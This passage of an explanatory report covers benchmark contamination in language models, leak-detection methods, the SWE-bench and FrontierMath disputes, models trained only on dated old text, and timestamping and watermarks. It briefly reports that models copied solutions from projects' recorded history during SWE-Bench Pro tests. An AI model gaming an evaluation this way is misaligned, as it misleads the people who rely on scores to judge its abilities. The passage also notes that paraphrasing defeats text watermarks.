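
Estimates from real leaks are smaller. OLMo 2's one-billion-parameter model answered 72.4 per cent of HellaSwag's WikiHow questions correctly, and 76.7 per cent of those whose answers were in its training data. But seven other models also did better on those same questions, by 0.5 to 2.6 points, so the leak probably raised OLMo 2's score on them by only a few points. On MMLU, the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 was 6.2 points more accurate on questions found in its training data than on the rest, but so was a Gaperon model trained on a different mixture. Those questions may be easier, or they may have leaked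 into both models' training data.

Quality filters can make leakage worse. Godey and colleagues hid 35 benchmark questions, with their answers, among nearly 100,000 web documents and had four filters rank them all. The DCLM filter, which OLMo 2's developers used, placed every question from MMLU and from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, in the top 5 per cent. Keeping only that 5 per cent would raise those questions' share of the corpus twentyfold. This fits the jump in MMLU matches between the two OLMo models, whose developers used different filters.

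Godey and colleagues also trained models on test questions deliberately. Their model with 8 billion parameters matched the average score of Qwen 2, a Chinese model of similar size, only once the questions made up 16 per cent of the final training mixture. Even at 75 per cent, it still got some answers wrong. The released version scored 70.1 on average, up from 67.1 before this training. The average for the model with 24 billion parameters rose much more, from 65.9 to 81.1. Some of the benefit carried over to tests outside the mixture. On CareQA, a set of healthcare questions, the smaller model went from 39 to as much as 56 per cent, so a new test of a familiar kind would not necessarily expose a developer who had cheated. When another model rated the smaller model's stories, the scores for coherence, style and originality fell by about half a point.

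The effect also depends on the task. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *DCR*, continued pretraining a small model on benchmark questions with their answers. Its accuracy rose from 29 to 92 per cent on SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative, but only from 5 to 10 per cent on GSM8K. Random guessing would score 50 per cent on SST-2, so it is likely that the model had been failing to answer in the required form and that some of the gain came from learning that form.

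An older check compares models' scores on a benchmark with their scores on new, similar questions, so nobody has to find the leaked ones. In 2024, researchers at the data company Scale AI had people write GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new arithmetic problems that matched GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some families of models scored several points lower on the new problems, which suggested that they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop, so leakage did not account for their ability.

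### What happened to SWE-bench Verified

From 2024, SWE-bench Verified was the standard programming test in announcements of new models. It contains 500 bug reports from 12 public Python projects, and a model passes if its fix satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI had released the test, but in February 2026 its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended that developers stop reporting scores on it.

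For each task, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns, varying its approach, to test what they had memorized. GPT-5 had the official solution, and a separate model checked that its prompts did not reveal too much of it. In some cases, all three models could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the task description, and Gemini did so when given only a task's identification number.

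This is convincing evidence that all three models were trained on some of the material, but it does not show how much their scores rose as a result. Much of what they reproduced is also part of the history of Django and other popular projects, which a model could learn without being trained on the benchmark.

OpenAI also had engineers review 138 tasks that one of its models often failed. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. One hidden test required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 added it after recalling that Django had introduced it around version 4.1. If nobody could pass the 82 flawed tasks without such knowledge, a model lacking it could score at most about 84 per cent. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent, so further gains would depend more on remembering the projects'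 history than on programming better. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests models, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, on which its probing had found fewer and milder leaks, but later withdrew that advice too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken, after the best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Cleaner training data would not have prevented this, because the copying happened during the test.

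### Detecting leakage

Searching for overlap requires the training data, which most companies keep private. These companies could run better searches than they do. Xu and colleagues argue that the companies stick to matching word sequences because a thorough search of trillions of tokens is expensive and does not improve the finished model. Spiesberger's team needed two days on eight high-end processors to search their 260 gigabytes.

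Other methods need only the model. A test that Oren and colleagues proposed in 2024 uses the order of the questions. A benchmark file usually lists its questions in an arbitrary order, so a model that has never seen the file should find that order no more probable than any other. The tester computes the probability that the model assigns to the whole file, then shuffles the questions $m$ times and counts the number $r$ of shuffled versions that are at least as probable as the original. The chance of so extreme a result without leakage is

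$$p = \frac{r+1}{m+1}$$

If none of 999 shuffled versions does as well, $p$ is 0.001. This is strong evidence, but the tester needs the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't reveal. The test also fails if the questions were scattered across separate web pages, or if the developer shuffled them before training.

Membership inference tries to establish whether a particular text was in the training data. One common version looks at the set $S$ of the text's least probable tokens, say the bottom fifth, and averages their log-probabilities:

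$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})$$

A text the model was trained on should contain fewer tokens that the model rates as very unlikely, and so score higher. The tester again needs token probabilities, along with similar texts that were certainly not in the training data, to establish a normal score. Such comparison texts are hard to get. If the suspect questions date from 2016 and the comparison questions from 2026, the scores may differ because the language and subjects have changed. The signal is also faint when a large model has been trained on a text only once, and Spiesberger and colleagues expect such methods to miss reworded questions.

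A canary string is a long random code that a benchmark's creators put in their files. Developers can remove any document containing it from their training data, and testers can check whether a model can complete it. The code is too long to guess, so a model that can complete it has almost certainly trained on a page containing it, though that page may have been about the benchmark rather than a copy of its questions. The method relies on developers filtering for the code and on everyone who copies the questions also copying the code, which a student pasting three questions into a blog post probably won't do.

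With all of these methods, a positive result is much stronger evidence of a leak than a negative result is of no leak. There is also no good way to correct a score once a leak has been found. Xu and colleagues quiz a model about a benchmark, turn its answers into a risk factor between 0 and 1, and multiply its accuracy by one minus that factor. For a small Qwen model on SST-2, this reduced accuracy from 73.2 to 42.6 per cent, which is worse than guessing. They caution that the adjusted figure is not the model's true performance.

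### Keeping questions unseen

Changing the names and numbers in an old benchmark is the easiest remedy. It stops a model from reciting a memorised answer, but the variants keep the logic of the original questions, and training on variants of MuSR raised scores as much as training on exact copies did.

Questions newer than a model's training data are safer. LiveCodeBench, for example, collects programming contest problems along with their dates, so a tester can use only those published after a model's training data ends. Once a newer model trains on those problems, testers need new ones. Old test results can also mislead people about current performance, even if no questions have leaked. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) used a model's old LiveCodeBench results to predict its score in the following month, and the error more than doubled as the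 results aged from one month to twelve.

A secret test set can stay useful longer than a public one and allows comparisons between models released years apart. A public archive can't become a secret test, however old or well documented it is, because people may already have trained models on it and withdrawing it would not remove existing copies.

A public archive can, however, serve as the training corpus for a model whose tests are written later. If every document the model learned from dates from before 2022, none can contain a question first written in 2024, so the tester does not need to search for it. The cutoff must also cover the examples used after pretraining. This guarantee would fail if those examples included synthetic data from a 2026 model, which could contain material from later tests, or if the model could search the web during the test.

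Even then, the guarantee covers a question's wording and any later facts it depends on, but not its logic. A new list-flattening exercise written in 2024 would still test a skill that the old corpus demonstrates many times.

An early cutoff can also make a model worse at predicting newer text. Thomas and colleagues trained a separate 411-million-parameter model on each year of web text from three corpora. A model's loss on another year's text rose with the distance between the years, and rose faster when the test text was newer than the training text. A model limited to old text may therefore do badly on a new question because the subject is unfamiliar, and the tester would have to distinguish this from poor reasoning.

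### The dispute over FrontierMath

Keeping a test secret works only if the people who hold it can be trusted. In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of original and very hard mathematics problems. To keep the problems confidential, it told the mathematicians who wrote them to avoid even email and shared online editors. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which it said had solved about 25 per cent of the FrontierMath problems. That day, Epoch AI added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support.

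A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, then complained that many contributors had not known who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied in the comments that not telling them had been a mistake. He confirmed that OpenAI had access to much of the dataset and said there was a "verbal agreement" that it would not train on the material.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* described the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the statements and solutions for all but 50, for which it would receive only the statements. Epoch AI could publish results for any company's models but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It had also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's role publicly, though it could have told contributors that an unnamed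 AI company was the sponsor.

The 50-problem holdout was still unfinished, so nobody outside OpenAI could check the o3 result on problems whose solutions OpenAI didn't have. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed the score but said Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it had done that check, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

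Commenters on LessWrong wanted the promise in writing, and one contributor asked how anybody would verify it. Others thought a ban on training did not address the main problem, because a company can benefit from a test without training on it. Suppose OpenAI tested 20 versions of a model on 300 problems, and each version could solve 25 per cent of such problems. If the versions' errors were independent, the highest score would typically be nearly 5 percentage points too high by luck alone. Repeated testing also helps a company see which changes to its methods are working, and OpenAI's competitors did not have that help. Besiroglu replied that AI companies themselves benefit greatly from uncontaminated tests. Such tests do help their research, but it is less clear that they help companies when they announce results.

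Later results give little sign that access inflated OpenAI's scores. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that in the three easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 per cent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 per cent of those whose solutions it lacked. In Tier 4, the hardest, it solved 25 per cent of the problems OpenAI had and 55 per cent of those it did not. Neither difference was statistically significant. But the easier tiers had only 53 held-out problems, so the margin of error on the 10-point gap is about 15 points either way, and the data are compatible with a large advantage or none. The Tier 4 comparison is better designed because Epoch AI withheld the problems as well as the solutions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* shows that an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, also solved more of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could not see than of those it could.

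Keeping the questions secret did not ensure that their answers were unpublished. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the work. The problem's author had not known about the paper.

Mistakes also went unnoticed because the problems were secret and few people could check them. A revision in June 2026 dealt with errors in 42 per cent of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. OpenAI had noticed more errors than expected while testing its models, henry (2026) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* for the Chinese outlet QbitAI. The access that critics objected to was therefore useful for finding errors.

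By September 2026, models could solve nearly all of Tier 4 anyway. The best score was about 5 per cent when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 per cent, solving 40 of the 41 private problems, including the last one that no model had solved before. OpenAI's privileged access can't be the main reason, since Claude Fable 5, from its competitor Anthropic, had already scored 90.2 per cent. The models had become so good at this kind of mathematics that the test was no longer useful for comparing the best of them, and better secrecy would not have prevented that.

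Epoch AI has since turned to problems that have no known answer to leak. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* presents 68 questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof. GPT-6 Astra solved two. Once a proof is published, later models can train on it, so the problem can test only earlier models.

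## Human text of known date as a control

In a comparison, the control is the side whose condition the researcher already knows. Researchers already use text of known date as a control in two ways. Text from before ChatGPT can be a control for machine writing, because chatbots wrote almost none of it. Text from before an event can be a control for hindsight, because its writers could not have known what would happen.

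### Calibrating detectors on old abstracts

To keep false accusations rare, the maker of a detector needs text that people certainly wrote. Visokay and colleagues used web pages from before 2022 for this. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) used 34,925 abstracts that the journal PNAS published between 2009 and 2018. They had 4,000 of these rewritten by 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, released between June 2023 and August 2026, and trained detectors to tell the rewrites from the originals. They used the other 30,925 to set each detector's threshold so that it would flag 1 per cent of human abstracts.

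Each rewrite covers the same research as its original, so a detector can't tell them apart by subject. The researchers also replaced the models' curly quotation marks and long dashes with plain characters. The old abstracts had lost such typography when they were added to a database, and a detector might otherwise have learned to rely on that difference.

Detectors trained on the model they were judging caught a median of 99.9 per cent of its rewrites. Those trained only on the same company's earlier models caught at least 85 per cent of rewrites for 18 of 20 models, but only 26.6 per cent for GPT-5 and 3.8 per cent for Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model and the newest in the study. Detectors trained on newer models could also fail on older ones. Those trained on OpenAI's three latest models caught at most 0.2 per cent of GPT-4's rewrites. Failures coincided with abrupt changes in vocabulary and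 did not build up steadily over time, so a detector's age does not reliably indicate whether it still works.

An editor could run all 23 detectors and flag any abstract that at least one of them flags. If their mistakes were independent, this would flag $1-0.99^{23}$, or about 21 per cent, of human abstracts. The mistakes overlap, so the actual figure was 11.9 per cent. A single detector trained on all 23 models flagged 0.8 per cent of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. A commercial version of Pangram flagged one of 5,000 old abstracts but classified 80 per cent of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites as fully human.

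Scientific abstracts written before chatbots existed can still be used to measure how often a detector wrongly flags human writing, but the machine-written examples need renewing with every major model release. A detector might flag today's scientists more often than these abstracts suggest, even when they write unaided, because they may have picked up phrases from the chatbot prose they read.

The machine-written text in such a comparison can also disappear. In *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) built two collections that pair human texts with generated ones. They took 500 samples from BE21, a corpus of British English from around 2021, and 676 from Koditex, a Czech corpus, and had each model continue the first 500 words of each sample in the same style. The rest of the sample, about 1,500 words in English, is the human author's own continuation. Thirteen models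 produced 27 million tokens of English and 21.5 million of Czech. The researchers prioritized models available only through a company's online service, because companies withdraw them. They were too late to include the original GPT-3, which they consider "probably lost forever".

### Models that stop at a date

Dated text can also train a model that should know nothing of later events. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931. The cutoff is 1931 because American copyright has expired on works published through 1930. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, which was trained almost entirely on the Harvard Library books. For *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) assembled 294,369 Polish documents, mostly periodical issues, and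 trained three small models on them for about $104 in rented computing.

Researchers in finance use much later cutoffs. *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) and *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) each describe a series of models, one for every year, so that researchers can test predictions about a given year using a model whose training data ends the year before.

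| Model | Parameters | Training text | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens, English | End of 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens, English | 1913 |
| Wieszcz-XIX | 47, 107 and 349 million | 6.7 billion tokens (3.1 billion words), Polish | End of 1918 |
| DatedGPT | 1.3 billion | About 100 billion tokens per model, web pages | Every year from 2013 to 2024 |
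| PIT (Kelly and colleagues) | 1.5 and 4 billion | Up to 1 trillion tokens, web pages | Every year from 2013 to 2024 |

The finance models control for date but not for human authorship, and the latest ones have certainly learned from some chatbot prose.

### How later knowledge gets in

Date cutoffs are easiest to enforce for the finance models, because each web page in their training data is labeled with the date Common Crawl downloaded it. The page may be much older than that, but it can't contain anything written later.

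A library's catalogue date is less dependable, because it may refer to a series instead of the individual volume. TypewriterLM gave a date in November 1918, five years after its cutoff, when asked when Czecho-Slovakia was founded. Luo and colleagues traced the leak to *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. Later volumes had passed the date filter because the catalogue listed the year of the first one. An earlier version of the model could describe the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, apparently because of a congressional journal that began in 1789.

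Kocur searched his documents for signs of later writing, but some apparent signs also occurred in old text. "Stalin" appeared as a surname in the press of 1914, a loan from 1908 was due to run until 1968, and scanning software had misread the year 1289 as 1989 in an encyclopaedia. After checking examples by hand, he removed 3,733 documents, including duplicates and every document that contained "hitler". Thirteen of the removed documents were scans from a lending collection that holds modern editions. Nothing in their catalogue dates had indicated a problem.

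A modern edition may add a preface or footnotes to an old work, and a translation may be decades newer than its original. Kocur found 90 later texts still in his corpus, including Proust in a Polish translation from the late 1930s. He estimates that known or possible later text from this one source makes up between 0.04 and 0.38 per cent of the corpus, which is more than a million words even at the lower figure.

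Correcting scanning errors can introduce modern knowledge too. Levine and colleagues found that training on conventional machine transcriptions achieved only 30 per cent of the performance of training on human ones with the same amount of computation. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 per cent. Newer transcription models make fewer mistakes, but they sometimes insert modern facts. These insertions are worse than garbled words for this purpose because they read like part of the original.

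Later knowledge can also enter after pretraining, because current models often write the example conversations. Levine and colleagues began with material from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and letter-writing guides, but then used one Claude model to judge talkie's answers and another to hold conversations with it. An earlier, smaller version of talkie answered in listicles after this process.

Luo et al. and Yan et al. imposed a stricter rule, allowing answers to contain only words from a dated source document and common function words such as "the". This keeps out later vocabulary, but a current model still helped choose the examples, and a writer can arrange old words into a claim the source never made.

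To measure leakage, Luo and colleagues asked several models about 1,744 events from Wikipedia's timelines of 1700 to 2025. An answer counted as recall if it gave the right year and a correct detail that was not in the question. The conversational version of talkie recalled 34.5 per cent of the events before its cutoff and none after it. TypewriterLM recalled at most 6.2 per cent before its cutoff and 0.1 per cent (one event) after it. Under a looser rule that did not require the year, talkie recalled 0.9 per cent of the events after its cutoff and TypewriterLM recalled 0.6 per cent.

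These rates are low, but the test would probably miss most leaks in a model that recalls only one in sixteen events from its own period. The test also missed some leaks in talkie, whose developers report that the model can recall some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

### Prediction or memory

If a current model "predicts" the stock market crash of 2008, nobody can easily tell whether it worked the answer out or had read about it. A model that stops in 2007 cannot have read about it, provided its cutoff holds. Researchers usually check the cutoff by measuring how improbable the model finds descriptions of later events. For a text $x$ that is $b$ bytes long, the measure is

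$$\text{bits per byte} = -\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{b}$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the text. Dividing by bytes allows comparisons between models that split text into different tokens.

On nearly 5,000 event descriptions from the *New York Times*, talkie's figure rose after 1930, especially for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. In Luo and colleagues' test, the figure averaged 1.14 before the cutoff and 1.61 after it, while a modern Llama model's stayed roughly flat across the same decades. This is good evidence that the cutoff largely worked, but little evidence about foresight, because descriptions of later events also contain unfamiliar words. To test foresight, researchers would need to compare real events with equally plausible ones that never happened.

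Kocur tested vocabulary directly by comparing words of the period with later ones. His largest model needed 0.89 bits per byte for the period words and 3.95 for the later ones, while Bielik, a modern Polish model, needed 1.39 and 1.26. He had used some of the later words to exclude documents, so he tried 14 others, such as the Polish for "penicillin" and "helicopter", and got almost the same result. When asked what year the Berlin Wall fell, the model gave 1896 and described a collapsing building that killed a crown prince.

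An early cutoff also lets researchers test models on skills that nobody had at the time. Levine and colleagues gave models trained on pre-1931 text a few Python programs as examples and asked them to write others. These models solved far fewer problems than matched models trained on the modern web, and every correct program was a simple single line or a small change to an example. One model, talkie, was given a function that encodes a word by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. It can't have memorised the decoder from its training data, but the examples supplied nearly all of the code.

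A much harder test is whether a model can make a later discovery using only earlier knowledge. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Levine and colleagues suggest similar tests using later inventions, such as Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935, but have so far reported no rediscovery.

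A success would be convincing only if no later account had leaked into the training data and the questions contained no hints. A failure would be hard to interpret, because these models are weak by current standards and their training data is incomplete. For example, much of the physics that Einstein drew on was in German, and talkie was trained mainly on English text.

Part of an old-text model's apparent weakness on ordinary tests comes from its unfamiliarity with modern English. When Luo and colleagues had Claude rewrite questions about everyday situations in the English of around 1800, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36 to 40 per cent, while GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, fell from 48 to 41 per cent.

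### Hindsight in financial back-tests

A back-test applies a trading method to past data to see how much it would have earned. If the method uses a model trained on later text, the model may have learned from that text which shares rose. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) cites work by Benhenda showing that models can recall past values of the S&P 500 share index exactly. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes experiments in which telling a model to ignore later knowledge did not help. *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (2026), an audit of 91 papers on trading with language models, found that almost none of the papers whose training and test periods might overlap controlled for this.

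Yan and colleagues measured the effect on 61,290 company headlines from 2014 to 2024. A model rated each headline as good, bad or neutral for the company's share price, and a simulated portfolio bought shares with good news and bet against those with bad news. The test without hindsight used the previous year's model to rate each year's headlines, while the test with hindsight used the latest model in the series for all of them. The Sharpe ratio is the average return divided by its volatility, so a higher ratio means more return for the same risk.

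| Model | Sharpe ratio without hindsight | Sharpe ratio with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT, tuned to follow instructions | 3.20 | 3.65 |
| PIT, 4 billion parameters | 3.37 | 3.52 |
| The same, tuned to follow instructions | 0.86 | 1.46 |

Hindsight raised DatedGPT's Sharpe ratio by about 14 per cent. Yan and colleagues also report a "lookahead premium" of 26.4 basis points (0.264 percentage points), which is the extra next-day return associated with a typical difference between the two models' ratings. It does not measure how much hindsight inflated returns. Two models without hindsight could also produce a positive premium, because each misreads some headlines and their combined ratings predict better than either model's alone. The direct comparison of Sharpe ratios is easier to interpret.

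Other estimates vary widely. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) found only a modest effect when models used news to predict the next day's returns. Kelly and colleagues built monthly portfolios from news published between 2014 and May 2020 and found that models without hindsight did about as well as models trained on the whole period. However, they fitted trading weights to past returns using the models' numerical representations of news articles, rather than asking the models for predictions, so remembered prices had little opportunity to affect the result.

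The largest effect comes from trading agents, which make their own decisions. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a study called *Profit Mirage* found that their Sharpe ratios fell by 51 to 62 per cent after the models' training cutoff. Some of that fall could reflect different market conditions between the two periods. Yan and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing two models on the same headlines. Still, hindsight plausibly helps an agent choosing among well-known shares much more than it helps a small model rating headlines, because the agent can use a remembered price directly.

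Avoiding hindsight lowers a model's performance. Kelly and colleagues' best model averaged 58.1 per cent on seven reasoning tests, against 69.2 per cent for Google's Gemma 3 model of similar size, although they say that researchers give up "very little" performance. They attribute much of the gap between earlier dated models and ordinary ones to scale, and their larger models did narrow it.

### Authentic and accurate

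A verified old text is strong evidence of how people wrote at the time. Nobody alive can reliably write as an American fashion journalist of the 1870s would, so *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) takes its test answers from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. For some of the 866 questions, a model must fill a gap in a passage, and for others it must write as a particular kind of author.

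When the researchers compared the probabilities that models assigned to real and false answers, talkie did best. It chose correctly on 39.5 per cent of the gap-filling questions, compared with 18.2 per cent for its twin trained on the modern web. When models had to write their own answers, current commercial models did much better. On passages in a specified voice, GPT-6 Astra scored 71.4 and talkie 32.9, on a scale where genuine period answers average 90. GPT-6 can usually get within about four years of a target date, but it exaggerates, putting "thee" and "thou" where they don't belong, and it can make female characters too pious.

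Old documents are equally useful for checking quotations. If a chatbot attributes a sentence to an encyclopaedia of 1897, a reader with a reliable scan can check whether the sentence is there, but not whether it is true. One item in the *Chronologic* test asks how important the British official Thomas Babington Macaulay was to the rise of Western education in India, and two authentic sources disagree. A British commission wrote in 1882 that Macaulay's advocacy was decisive. The Indian historian Baman Das Basu wrote in 1922 that Indians had introduced Western education themselves, long before Macaulay's famous memorandum.

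Surviving printed text is also a biased sample. Underwood and colleagues searched for books by women and included the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man, but they note that published writing over-represents the experience of elites. Nearly four fifths of Kocur's text came from a single digital library in Kraków, so his corpus shares the gaps in that library's collection.

Models trained on old text reproduce its prejudices and also fabricate details. Given the heading "The Jewish question in Galicia", Kocur's 107-million-parameter model produced a stock antisemitic stereotype of the period, a tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. His largest model imitated a population study with made-up numbers, giving 700,000 foreign Jews and, three lines away, 82,000 Jews in the entire province. The prejudice is typical of some writing of the time, but the numbers are not evidence of what anyone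 then believed, so a historian who wants to cite the period has to go back to the original documents.

Even a genuine document may not settle a simple question about a date. The mineral report that leaked into TypewriterLM's training data dates the declaration of Czecho-Slovakia to 18 October 1918, when its leaders abroad issued a declaration in Washington. Histories usually give 28 October, when politicians in Prague proclaimed the new state. TypewriterLM answered 27 November, which matches neither date.

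## Proving when and by whom a text was written

A collection can serve as a control only if someone can show that its documents have the right dates, or that people wrote them. Dates are much easier to prove than authorship. For text from before ChatGPT, a reliable date is also good evidence that a person wrote it, although some older text was generated from templates or translated by machine. Later text needs separate evidence of authorship, and most of that evidence is easy to lose or fake.

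### Dates from pages, archives and libraries

The date on a web page is weak evidence, because the site's owner can change it at any time. Publishers often put a new date on an old article to make it look fresh. This does little harm to a corpus of old text, because it doesn't let new text in. Backdating is more dangerous, because someone who buys an expired domain can fill it with chatbot articles dated 2015, and the dates will fit the site's history.

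An archive capture is better evidence because someone other than the author made it. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine stores each page with the time its crawler downloaded it, and Dolezal and colleagues used each page's oldest capture in their study of new web text. A capture from 2019 proves that the captured text existed in 2019, but not that the text now at the same address did. A corpus builder therefore has to use the archived copy instead of the live page, and has to leave out a page that a person wrote in 2016 if the archive first captured it in 2024. This probably affects obscure sites the most.

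Printed books are even stronger evidence, because separate libraries hold copies of the same edition and a forger would have to replace them all. Many countries also have legal deposit laws, which require publishers to send new works to a national library. In Britain, a printed book must reach the British Library within a month of publication, so the library's records confirm the date. A single copy without such records proves much less, since anyone can print a book today with "1998" on its title page. Catalogue dates can also be wrong. A report from 1918, for example, entered TypewriterLM's training data under the date of the first volume in its series. Print is also expensive to use, because somebody has to scan it and correct the transcription.

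### Cryptographic timestamps

All of this evidence depends on trusting whoever keeps the records. A cryptographic timestamp largely removes that dependence.

The archivist first runs each file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a string of 256 bits. Changing a single comma produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same one. She then joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains, called the root. *Stampery Blockchain Timestamping Architecture (BTA)* (2017) describes this structure, which is known as a Merkle tree. Finally, she publishes the root somewhere that is hard to alter, such as a printed newspaper or the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger that thousands of computers copy.

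For four files with hashes $h_1$ to $h_4$, the root is

$$R = H\big(H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2)\;\|\;H(h_3 \,\|\, h_4)\big)$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining two strings. To prove that the first file was in the tree, the archivist supplies the file, $h_2$ and $H(h_3 \,\|\, h_4)$. Anyone can then recompute the root and compare it with the published one. Doubling the number of files adds only one hash to each proof, so even with 750 million files a proof needs about 30 hashes, or less than a kilobyte.

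In 2017, the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd timestamped a large collection of Internet Archive files with a single Bitcoin transaction. *How OpenTimestamps 'Carbon Dated' (almost) The Entire Internet With One Bitcoin Transaction* explains that the Archive publishes hashes of its files, so Todd could collect the hashes with about sixty lines of code and without downloading the files. He estimated that a separate transaction for every file would have cost $116 million.

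Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive* concluded that nobody, including the Archive itself, could now change the timestamped files unnoticed. This is broadly right, but Digital Journal's *Internet Archive ‘carbon dated’ using Bitcoin technology* reported that the timestamps covered books, films and software but not yet the Wayback Machine's captures of web pages, which a corpus builder would also want. The timestamps also relied on SHA-1, an older hash function, and earlier that year researchers had produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. Their method can't forge a replacement for somebody else's existing file, but a person who prepared two versions in advance could later swap them.

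The owner of a text must also store a small proof file to make its timestamp easy to check, according to *timestamping through the Singularity*, an essay that proposes timestamping about 90 million journal articles and 7 million books. The web page that offered the proofs for the Internet Archive's files was offline for more than five years. Several institutions could easily hold copies, since the proofs are small. They could also timestamp works they have no right to share, because a hash does not disclose the text.

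A timestamp proves that a file existed by a certain date, but not who wrote it. Someone could timestamp a novel generated by a chatbot and claim to have written it. If an archivist timestamps a file in December 2026 that is supposedly from 1998, she proves only that it existed in December 2026. This is still worth doing, because it makes later changes to the file detectable and distinguishes it from any "1998" document that someone fabricates in 2030.

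A timestamp also can't prove that a text wasn't written earlier. This doesn't matter for a corpus that has to be old, but it means a test writer can't use a timestamp to show that her questions are newer than a model's training data.

### Watermarks and signed credentials

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer adds to a model's output. In a scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the software uses the preceding token to divide the vocabulary at random into "green" and "red" tokens, and makes the model slightly more likely to choose a green one. It makes a new division at every step. Readers don't notice, but anyone who knows the rule for dividing the vocabulary can count the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green each time and $g$ of a text's $T$ tokens are green, the test statistic is

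$$z = \frac{g - T/2}{\sqrt{T}/2}$$

If 130 of a text's 200 tokens are green, its $z$ is 4.2, a score that fewer than one human text in 50,000 would reach by chance. A 40-token text with the same share of green tokens has a $z$ of only 1.9, which about one human text in 25 would reach by chance.

Paraphrasing weakens a text watermark, because replacing a word also changes how the software divides the vocabulary for the next one. Dolezal and colleagues call text watermarks "easily circumvented". Someone who runs an open-weight model on her own computer can usually avoid adding one. The absence of a watermark is therefore almost no evidence that a person wrote the text, though finding one is good evidence that a particular company's model produced it. A corpus builder can use watermarks to help remove machine-written text, but not to prove that people wrote the rest.

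Signed credentials could in principle certify human text. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. Software that follows it attaches a record to a file stating who or what produced the file and how it was edited. The record includes a hash of the content and a digital signature, so later changes to the content or the record can be detected. Dolezal and colleagues suggest verifying human origin in a similar way instead of relying on detectors.

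A digital signature proves only that the holder of a key vouched for the text. A newspaper's signature shows that an article came from the newspaper, but readers still have to trust its account of how the reporter wrote it. A camera can sign a photograph at the moment of exposure, but signing prose as it is typed wouldn't prove that the typist composed it, because the typist may be copying from another screen.

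Credentials are also easily lost. They disappear when someone copies an article's text into an email or when a crawler keeps only the main text. A missing credential is not evidence of machine authorship, since almost nothing written before the standard existed has one. Corpus builders who want to use credentials need to check them when they download a page and store them with the original file.

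### The European duty to mark output

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide text generators to mark their output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-generated. This duty, in Article 50(2), has applied since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply under a 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

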